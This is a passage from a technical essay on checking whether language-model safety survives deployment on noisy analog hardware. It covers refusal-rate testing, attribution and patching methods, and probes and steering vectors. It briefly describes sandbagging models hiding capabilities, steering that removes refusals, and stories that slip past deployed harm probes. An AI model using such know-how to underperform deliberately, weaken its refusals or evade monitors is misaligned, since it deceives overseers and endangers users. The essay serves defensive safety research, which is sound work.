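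The evidence suggests that noise often weakens refusals in models that still write fluently, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models and kinds of noise. A model that scores well on benchmarks when run on a noisy chip may therefore still fail to refuse requests it should. All of these safety experiments simulated the noise on digital hardware.

### Noise as a remedy

Developers can also make safety training more robust by adding noise during training. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful prompts produce similar activations, and that noise scatters these among the activations of harmless prompts. Their defence, QuadA, modifies direct preference optimisation by injecting noise into the few layers where it does the most damage and rewarding the model for keeping the activations of harmful prompts close together.

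After this training, the harmful-answer rate at the worst noise level was about 1% or less in all ten models. Llama-3.1-8B trained without the noise had a rate of 62%. The training noise had to be set carefully, since raising it by just 10% left the rate at 46%. This sensitivity would be awkward for analog chips, whose noise varies, although models trained at the right level stayed safe over a wide range of noise in use.

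Liu and colleagues added a short zeroth-order stage after ordinary safety training. This stage scores slightly altered copies of the model, so it favours weights that stay safe when changed slightly. Under strong weight noise, ordinary safety training cut the HarmBench rate from 16.7% to 12.0%, and the extra stage cut it to 10.7%. The second reduction is small and would amount to four answers in a test of 300 prompts, a size consistent with the published rates. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) pursues the same aim by making preference training less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

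Two other results show that noise can help a developer while the model is in use. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence against prompts designed to defeat safety training. The method adds noise to a model's representation of the prompt and combines the results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that weight noise can considerably improve the scores of models trained or told to underperform. Noise seems able to disrupt trained behaviour whether or not the developer wants that behaviour.

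### An acceptance test

To find out whether alignment survived the move, a developer has to measure it on the chips. The test should compare the original model on a GPU, the prepared model on a GPU, and the prepared model on several chips, so that the effects of preparation can be separated from those of the hardware. Each setup should get the same harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and ability tests. The ability tests are needed because a chip may give no harmful answers only because it is too faulty to run the model properly.

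Using the same prompts everywhere makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the digital model refuses 164 of 200 harmful requests and a chip refuses 150. The difference is 7 points. Treated as two separate samples, the rates have a combined standard error of 4.1 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Now suppose the chip answered 20 requests that the digital model refused, and refused 6 that the digital model answered. The standard error of the difference is then

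√(20 + 6 − (20 − 6)²/200) / 200 = 2.5 points,

and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The developer should also read the 20 new answers. If 13 requests had changed in each direction, the refusal rate would be the same as before, but the chip would still be giving 13 harmful answers that the digital model did not.

An average refusal rate across chips can hide bad ones. If refusal rates follow a bell curve with the mean and spread that Büchel and colleagues found for the unprepared Phi-3-mini, about one chip in twenty would refuse fewer than 62% of harmful requests. For the prepared model, that threshold is 77%. If the spread is wide, every chip needs its own test before it ships.

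Each prompt should also be run several times on each chip, because read noise can change the answer. If a chip refuses a request 98% of the time, there is a 64% chance that it will answer at least once in 50 independent attempts. If a chip gives no harmful answers to n different requests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests.

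Classifiers can disagree as much as they did for Liu and colleagues, so people should check a sample of the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier marked a harmless answer as harmful, and they retrained it on 120 examples they labelled by hand. The developer should also decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, for both harmful and harmless requests.

Because conductance drifts, a chip that passes a test may not pass it later. Under the power law for phase-change memory, conductance falls by the same fraction each time the time since programming grows tenfold, so it is sensible to test at one hour, ten hours, four days, six weeks and fourteen months. To avoid delaying sales, a company can keep a few chips that it programmed earlier and test them at each age before its customers' chips reach it. Reprogramming a chip or updating its adapter restarts the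 schedule.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a physical chip. The two closest studies each cover part of it. Büchel and colleagues reported refusal rates, with error bars, for ten simulated chips, but they simulated drift on only two question-answering benchmarks. Feng and colleagues ran the main multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model on real chips, but they tested mathematics, not refusals. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so running it on a cluster like theirs would add little work.

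## Tracing an output to its causes

If a chip answers a harmful request that its digital master copy refuses, the developer will want to know which words in the prompt, which parts of the model and which training examples were responsible. On digital hardware, gradients give quick estimates of all three. Without gradients, the developer usually has to change something and run the model again. This takes far more runs, and noise multiplies the number further.

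### Words in the prompt

Gradient-times-input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In the network with three weights, those derivatives are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6. The inputs are 1 and 2, so their contributions are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2, which add up to the output, −0.2. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute the contributions of all the inputs.

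The scores are exact here only because the network is linear. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is F = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where x₁ is 1 if the prompt contains one alarming word and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is the same for a second alarming word. When both words are present, F is 1, and a small change in either input leaves it at 1. Both derivatives are zero, so gradient-times-input gives each word a score of zero, even though the words caused the refusal.

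Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's usual representation. In the example, the derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each word scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is 1 here. This property is called completeness. The method requires more computation, however. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), approximating the integral to within 5% takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

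A high score does not prove that a word caused the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies all gradient-based scores as associations relative to a chosen baseline, and treats them as causal only under further assumptions.

A more direct test is to mask a word and see whether the output changes. This only requires querying the model, so it works on any hardware. But masking one word at a time fails in the example too, because either word is enough to keep F at 1. The inspector has to mask both, and a prompt of n words has 2ⁿ possible combinations of words to mask.

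*SPEX* (2025) describes a way to search these combinations without trying them all. It masks many sets of words and looks for the few interactions that account for the results. In a text of 128 sentences, it picked out the three sentences that people had marked as jointly important. The method can take tens of thousands of runs. Butler and Agarwal (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of ten by using the fact that when a large group of words matters jointly, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

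*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Otherwise the output may change because masked text is unfamiliar to the model rather than because the missing word mattered.

### Parts of the model

Activation patching applies the same idea inside the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, one asking which country Barcelona is in and the other asking the same about Beijing. The experimenter runs the Beijing prompt and records one activation, then runs the Barcelona prompt with the corresponding activation replaced by the recorded one. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, that part of the model was carrying information about the city.

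If a is the original activation, δ the difference between the two activations and M the score that the experimenter measures, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Activation patching requires hardware that lets the experimenter read and write activations, but it does not need a backward pass. The difficulty is the number of runs, since each patch takes one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

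Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once. The estimate for each part is

Δ̂ = δ × ∂M/∂a.

Two forward passes, one per prompt, give every δ, and one backward pass gives every derivative. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which more rigorous techniques can then test.

The small network shows why the estimates need testing. Changing its activation from −0.1 to 0.4 gives the correct output and reduces the loss from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. Attribution patching multiplies the derivative of the loss at −0.1, which is −4, by the change in activation, δ = 0.5, and gives −2. This estimate is twice the true effect because the slope flattens as the loss approaches its minimum.

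### How wrong the gradient can be

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports similar errors in real models. Its gradient estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in directly measured effects and overestimated those effects by about a factor of two.

The gradient can also make an important part look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes. The first is saturation, as with the two alarming words. If a part feeds into a function that is locally flat, its derivative is close to zero even when a large change to the part would matter. The second is cancellation, where a part raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. A small error in estimating either effect can then hide the difference between the two.

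*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in gradient estimates for 14 combinations of model and task. Across these combinations, the average error on the five most important parts was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head (a unit that moves information between words) in GPT-2 ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

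Their remedy adds the curvature term ½δ² × ∂²M/∂a². In the small network this equals ½ × 0.25 × 8 = 1, which corrects the estimate from −2 to exactly −1. In language models, a single correction sometimes overshoots, so they also split the patch into five smaller steps:

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, identifying who received something | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
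| Llama-3.1-8B, same task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, same task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction hardly helps with factual recall. It also requires two backward passes for each attention head, according to Zhang and Wang, whereas patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer.

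Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use direct patches to correct the gradient estimates. Because the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign, they patch a small sample of parts, find the median error of the gradient estimates, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining direct patches on the parts with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 direct patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the parts with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since taking the correction from the parts with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings.

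In some models, the gradient estimates do not predict the patching results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. Changes to directions in the instructions had the largest positive effect of any kind of change according to the gradient estimates, but a negative effect according to patching.

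Direct patching is the standard in all of these comparisons, and it needs no backward pass. Hardware that can't run one therefore still allows the more reliable measurement, but experimenters lose the quick search for where to measure.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how the parts of a model affect one another as it produces an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) build these graphs by first training a replacement for the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The replacement consists of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature, each input token and each likely output, and error nodes for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

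The backward pass supplies the connections. The strength of the connection from a source s to a target t is

A = aₛ × ∂hₜ/∂aₛ,

where aₛ is the activation of the source and hₜ is the total input to the target. This is gradient-times-input between two internal nodes. During the backward pass, Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation factors at their recorded values. Everything that remains is linear, so saturation cannot distort the derivative.

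Each target needs its own backward pass. A 50-token prompt with about a hundred active features per token has about 5,000 targets. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and work back only through the most influential features.

Because the remaining paths are linear, forward runs could in principle give the same connections. An engineer would hold the same quantities fixed, add one feature's contribution to the run, and measure the change in the input to every later feature. This takes one forward run per source instead of one backward pass per target, so the total number of passes would be similar. A hybrid chip might allow this, since it usually computes attention digitally. But the engineer would have to repeat each run many times because of noise, and forward runs cannot start from the output and skip the features that don't affect it.

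Holding attention fixed also limits what the graphs can show. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for the option marked B, but not to whatever had identified 1945 as correct. Lindsey (2025) later extended the method to attention. Error nodes can also hide causes. When the model refused a garbled request to write malware, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

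### Training examples

Training data affects an output only through the weights, which makes its influence harder to trace. An influence function estimates how some output f would change if developers had left one example out of training:

change in f ≈ (1/N) × g_fᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here N is the number of training examples, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and g_f is the gradient of the output, both with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves. Leaving out an example removes its gradient's contribution to training, and H⁻¹ converts that missing contribution into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

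A model with one weight θ can learn the average of 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the mean of ½(θ − y)² over the three values of y. The trained weight is 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. If f is θ itself, the formula predicts that leaving out the 6 would change the weight by ⅓ × 1 × (−3) = −1. The true change is −1.5, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. For an average of N numbers, the prediction is smaller than the true change by a fraction 1/N, so it becomes more accurate as N grows.

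The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the Hessian of a deep network also generally has no exact inverse, because the loss does not curve in some directions. Researchers therefore use approximations. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices, and adds a damping term to keep the inverse finite. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that others have applied influence functions to language models with 50 billion weights.

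*LoRIF* (2026) identifies gradient storage as a separate bottleneck for repeated queries about a large dataset. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an eight-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes, and a million of them would take up 16 petabytes. For a low-rank adapter with 0.5% as many weights, a million gradients would take up 80 terabytes, which is another reason to confine later training to an adapter.

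In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the Hessian by differentiating through the whole training process. They tested the predictions by retraining models without random 1% subsets of the data. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

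This accuracy depends on bit-exact repetition. The backward pass has to visit every intermediate state of training in reverse order, and there are too many to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. For a million training steps, its formula gives about 60 saved states and six million extra steps if each stretch of training is split into ten. A device trained in place would end up in a slightly different state each time training was rerun, so the method could not work on it.

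Even on digital hardware, the method can fail over long runs. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation overflowed on a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. With a fix for the overflow, the correlation between the method's results and those of actual retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a larger model.

An engineer without gradients could compute a cruder score by perturbing the weights at random and checking whether the losses on a training example and the suspicious output rise and fall together. For small perturbations, the covariance of the two losses is proportional to the dot product of their gradients, g_fᵀgᵢ, which is the influence formula without the Hessian. But if the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.01, it would take about 40,000 perturbations to detect the covariance at two standard errors, even without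 measurement noise. The score would probably be of little use anyway, since *MathaMAGICal* reports that a score based on the same product had almost no correlation with the results of retraining.

For a model trained digitally, the tracing should be done on the master copy and requires the original training data. For a device trained in place, the practical option is to retrain it several times without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining can test a hypothesis about a particular dataset, but it is not a workable way to search through millions of examples.

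### The price of losing gradients

Suppose a noisy chip reports a score, such as the log-probability of an answer, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per run, and patching one part changes the true score by 0.01. After n runs with the patch and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.05 × √(2/n).

Each part needs 200 runs for the effect to equal two standard errors, so testing 10,000 parts one at a time takes about two million runs for a single pair of prompts. On an exact machine, attribution patching estimates the effects of all the parts with two forward passes and one backward pass.

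Most of this gap comes from the missing gradient. An exact machine with no backward pass could patch the parts one by one in about 10,000 passes, roughly 3,300 times as many as attribution patching needs. Noise multiplies that number by another 200. An analog chip that uses a fortieth of a GPU's energy per pass would therefore still use far more energy in total.

Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold. If none of the 10,000 parts had any effect, about 450 would pass by chance, and a part with a true effect of 0.01 would pass only half the time. Catching 98% of such parts with only about one false alarm would take nine times as many runs, or 18 million. Retesting only the parts that look promising would take far fewer runs.

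Every comparison can use the same unpatched runs, so an experimenter can halve the total number of runs to roughly a million by running the unpatched condition about 10,000 times and each patch only about 100 times. Patching at the converters doesn't change the memory cells, so programming errors are the same in both conditions and largely cancel. Drift doesn't cancel if all the unpatched runs come first, so the experimenter should interleave patched and unpatched runs.

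Large effects take far fewer runs to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. An effect of 0.1 needs only two runs per condition. If a single component controls whether a model refuses, researchers may find it quickly even on a noisy chip.

One prompt is rarely enough to measure a connection's effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched the connections in GPT-2 directly and found that a connection's effect often varied between prompts by about half its average. Gradient estimates of the effects varied more, often by more than their average. Covering many prompts on a noisy chip takes almost no extra runs. If an effect averages 0.01 and varies by 0.005 between prompts, running 200 different prompts once each with and without the patch, rather than one prompt 200 times, adds only about 0.5% to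 the variance of the measured difference.

### Testing parts in groups

An experimenter can save far more by patching many parts in the same run. Suppose each run patches a random 1% of the 10,000 parts. To estimate one part's effect, the experimenter compares the average score of the runs that included it with the average of those that did not. If a fraction p of the parts is patched in each of n runs, the standard error is

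0.05 / √(n × p × (1 − p)),

provided the effects of the other parts add little variation. With p = 0.01, a standard error of 0.005 takes about 10,100 runs in total, 200 times fewer than testing parts one at a time. With p = 0.5, it takes only 400.

The saving depends on the parts' effects adding up, and often they don't. If two parts can each do the same job, patching either one alone changes nothing, but patching both changes a lot. Replacing half of a model's activations at once would probably disrupt it so badly that the score would be little use for judging any single part. Replacing smaller groups disrupts the model less but also saves less. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) disables random sets of parts and fits a linear regression to the results, which also assumes that the effects add up. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that measuring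 all the interactions among n parts would take 2ⁿ runs.

Kramár and colleagues tested several kinds of group patching on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. These methods needed fewer runs than patching each part individually, but attribution patching beat all of them.

Another approach is to test a large group of parts and split it only if it matters. Finding k important parts among n takes on the order of k log n tests. For ten parts among 10,000, that is about 133 tests, or roughly 27,000 runs at 200 runs per test. The formula assumes that a group matters only if it contains a part that matters by itself. The method can also miss important parts if their effects have opposite signs and cancel within a group.

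In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tried splitting on a simulation of the neurons that control walking in a fly, where they knew the assumption was false. An earlier study had reduced the circuit to 148 neurons, including three essential to the walking rhythm. Splitting found exactly this circuit in three of seven attempts and one of the same size in two more, within 66 to 97 evaluations. A different grouping method still had 221 neurons after 400 evaluations. Mahdavi and colleagues could give the intact and reduced circuits identical random numbers in the simulation, unlike on a physical chip, which removed much of the noise from the comparison.

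Some recent methods avoid both gradients and repeated runs. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit for an output backwards through a model, using only what the model computed in a single forward pass. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also uses one forward pass to find the signals that make attention heads attend to particular words. Such methods could suit hardware whose weights and activations an engineer can read accurately.

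Their results need checking by direct patching, because a part's visible contribution can be a poor guide to its importance. *reward-lens* (2026) scores the parts of reward models by how much each adds directly to the final reward. For one pair of answers, the last layers had the highest scores but almost no effect when patched. The first layers had the largest effects, because every later layer depends on their output.

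### When the twin explains itself

A developer with a digital twin or a master copy can run attribution patching on it to rank all 10,000 parts, then patch only the 100 highest-ranked parts on the chip. At 200 runs each, that takes about 20,000 runs on the chip instead of two million.

The shortlist may leave out important parts. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random groups of the parts that were left out and calculating an upper limit on the effect any of them could have. This check can also be used on a chip. The limit relies on the parts' effects adding up, so it is least reliable where parts can compensate for one another.

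A more serious problem, as in the vowel experiment, is that the twin's gradient describes only the twin. Anthropic's attribution graphs have the same problem in software because they come from a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues add error terms so that the replacement exactly reproduces every output of the original on the prompt under study. Yet when they disturbed both models in the same way, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further with each layer. A twin that matches a chip's outputs, or even its recorded activations, may therefore still respond differently to a patch.

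Checking an explanation on the twin cannot reveal this kind of error. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, notes that experiments on its replacement model agree with the graph by construction, so only experiments on the original model can test the graph. For a chip, this means using the twin to predict the effects of some patches, then measuring those effects on the device. The patches should include randomly chosen parts as well as the highest-ranked ones, since Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that errors on the top-ranked parts reveal little about the rest.

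The twin is least reliable for the answers that most need explaining. If the chip answers a harmful request and the master copy refuses it, a gradient computed on the master copy explains the refusal, not the harmful answer. The developer could load the chip's measured conductances into the twin and check whether it gives the harmful answer too. If it does, its gradients are a reasonable place to start looking for the cause. If it doesn't, the cause may be something the twin leaves out, such as read noise or the converters, and the developer has to look for it on the chip itself.

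## Reading and steering activations

Tracing the cause of a single output takes many runs of the model on a chip that cannot compute gradients. Checking the activations for a known sign of trouble, such as a harmful request, or pushing them in a chosen direction takes far fewer runs. Engineers need to read and write activations to do this, but most of the methods don't need the model's gradients.

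### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a layer's activations to indicate whether some property is present. Its score for activations h is w · h + b, where w holds the probe's weights and b is an offset, and a score above zero counts as a detection. To build a probe, engineers run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit w and b to the labels. The fitting may use the probe's gradients but doesn't need the model's, so an ordinary computer can do it from the recordings.

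Suppose a layer has just two activations, and four prompts produce these values:

| Prompt | Activations h | (1, −1) · h | (2, 1) · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful B | (4, 3) | 1 | 11 |
| Harmless A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless B | (2, 2) | 0 | 6 |

With w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, a probe gives both harmful prompts a score of 0.5 and both harmless ones −0.5.

A steering vector is usually the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Here the harmful prompts average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so the vector v is (2, 1). To steer the model, an engineer adds αv to the activation h during a run, where α is the strength. With α = 1, Harmless A moves from (0, 0) to (2, 1), where Harmful A was, and Harmless B moves to (4, 3). If these activations make the model refuse, it will now refuse the harmless requests too. Subtracting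 v from the harmful prompts' activations would then stop the model from refusing them.

The best direction for detecting a property can be poor for steering. In the example, adding (1, −1) to Harmless A gives (1, −1), which triggers the probe but resembles neither harmful prompt. The direction (2, 1) is an unreliable detector because Harmless B scores higher on it than Harmful A.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same split in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a range of directions

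w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v,

where Σ describes how activations vary within each set of prompts, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far to ignore that variation. In the example, a tiny λ gives the direction (1, −1), a huge one gives (2, 1), and one equal to the average variance gives (1, 0). Probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best near the average variance, where a positive example outscored a negative one 96–98% of the time. Steering worked best closer to v. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of v's effect on the model's answers when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Engineers should therefore fit the probe and the steering vector separately, which costs little because both can use the same recordings.

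### Sparse autoencoders

For a probe or a steering vector, someone has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts without labels. It is a separate network that turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = f(xW₁ + b₁) and x̂ = zW₂ + b₂,

where f sets every value below a threshold to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises as

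|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z).

This formula does not include the model that produced x, so training the autoencoder requires gradients through W₁ and W₂ but not through the model. A GPU can therefore train the autoencoder on activations recorded from a chip that cannot run a backward pass.

Each entry of z is a feature, like a node in an attribution graph. To steer with a feature, an engineer sets it to a chosen value, computes the new reconstruction, and adds back the original error x − x̂, which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

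The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a 512-feature autoencoder had a match in another trained from different starting weights. With 32,768 features, 54.5% did. Two chips may therefore be alike even if autoencoders trained on them find different features.

### Methods that need the model's gradients

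An engineer can also find a steering vector by optimisation, adjusting it step by step to make the desired answers more probable. Each step requires a backward pass from the output to the layer where the vector is added. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with simpler ones on 500 concepts in two small Gemma models. The supervised methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. The detection column shows how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it.

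| Method | Backward pass through the model | Detection | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| Low-rank adapter | Yes | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector optimised for both tasks | Yes | 93.8% | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | No | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | No | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| Vector optimised for steering alone | Yes | 91.2% | 0.026 |

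Using the model's gradients gave no advantage in detection. In steering, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of averages, but the other optimised vector scored lowest. Prompting, which requires no access to activations, scored highest.

A device that can't run a backward pass might still optimise a steering vector with an evolutionary algorithm. For Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 entries, only about twice as many numbers as ESSA evolved for a model of similar size. This approach has not been tested against ReFT-r1.

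The weak result for autoencoders came partly from poor descriptions of their features. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and in several subject areas the features then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the adapter in *AxBench*. The features still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, so their result applies to good features rather than typical ones.

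### Failures and side effects

Steering works best where a model's answers are already inconsistent. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them towards "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that a model had given inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those it had repeated consistently. The models also abstained more often on questions they had answered correctly, by 1 to 7 points.

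A steering vector that works on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the task, to prompts whose activations point away from the steering direction.

Steering can also weaken safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors built for other purposes interfered with refusals, changing how often attacks succeeded and making models refuse harmless requests more often. Strong steering damages the text as well. Makarov (*One Vector or Many?*, 2026) removed 76–85% of the toxicity from two small models' output with a difference of averages, but median perplexity rose by about a third. Bhandari and Wade (*Steering Under Compression*,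 2026) shortened models' written reasoning by only 12–30% before the output abruptly broke down.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes that Google has deployed. A linear probe averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful words hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that scored short windows of ten tokens and kept the highest score missed 3%, although it was trained only on short prompts. Running it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each request. It still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

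Probes may also respond to prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Accurate detection also doesn't guarantee a timely warning. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), probes on a Mistral model detected 99% of the cases in which the model got stuck repeating itself, but gave no useful signal before the repetition began.

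### Where engineers can reach the activations

On a hybrid analog chip, digital logic handles the activations between tiles, so it can compute a probe's score or add a steering vector there. The converters limit precision, but steering can still work when it changes each activation by less than one converter step. Suppose a converter has 256 levels between −10 and 10, which makes each step 0.078. A steering vector of length 1 spread evenly over 4,096 activations changes each by 0.016, a fifth of a step. Most activations round to the same level as before, but about one in five moves by a whole step, so the average change is still about 0.016. The total change along the steering vector is then 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

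Random errors also have little effect on a probe's score. Rasch and colleagues found a typical error of 15% in a layer's result. If that error is independent across 4,096 activations, only about 1/64 of it lies along any one probe direction, so the probe's score is off by about 0.2% of the length of the activation vector. Errors that many activations share do not cancel in this way.

Probes that keep only the highest score across tokens are more sensitive to noise. Among a million independent noise values, the largest is usually almost five standard deviations above the mean. A threshold set on exact hardware could therefore trigger false alarms on long, harmless prompts when the probe runs on a noisy chip. Averaging over ten tokens reduces independent noise by a factor of about three, but the engineer would still have to set the threshold on the noisy chip.

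If a processor stays analog or optical across many layers, the activations between those layers can't be read or changed unless its designers build in a way to do so. For example, *A Fully Hardware Implemented Accelerator Design in ReRAM Analog Computing without ADCs* (2024) proposes using the hardware's noise to imitate a network's nonlinear functions, which avoids measuring the array's output precisely.

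Designers could provide limited access with little extra hardware. A probe is a weighted sum, which is what one column of an analog array computes, so a spare column could hold the probe's weights and would need only one converter to read out its score. A spare row could hold a steering vector. Its currents would add to the layer's output, and the row's voltage would set the strength. An optical chip could divert a little light to a detector, though this would weaken the signal. These are inferences from how the arrays work. Fitting a probe would still require recordings of the full activations, so the probe would have to come from a digital master copy or a more accessible chip.

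### Using a master copy's vectors on a chip

If vectors from the master copy work on every chip, a developer can find them once and ship them with the model. The closest evidence comes from digital models with rounded weights. Bhandari and Wade computed steering vectors separately at each precision. The vectors from 8-bit models had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the full-precision ones, and those from 4-bit models had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. At 0.945, the full-precision vector's component along the 4-bit model's own vector is 94.5% of its length. The perpendicular component is about a third of its length and may cause side effects.

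Makarov directly tested whether a difference vector from a full-precision model still works after the model is rounded to 4 bits. Rounding moved the average activations by 7–11%, but the original vector reduced toxicity about as well as one recomputed on the rounded model. Within the 95% intervals, the original vector was worse by at most 14% of the toxicity that remained after steering.

Probes can tolerate even larger changes. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two further-trained versions of the original model. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes ranked prompts almost as accurately as before, partly because the turn was towards directions in which prompts barely vary. Probes may therefore also keep working after the retraining that prepares a model for noisy hardware.

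Analog errors differ between chips and over time, whereas rounding and retraining change a model once and have the same effect on every copy. Averaging reduces read noise. With 200 prompts in each set, the steering vector has a tenth of the read noise in a single activation.

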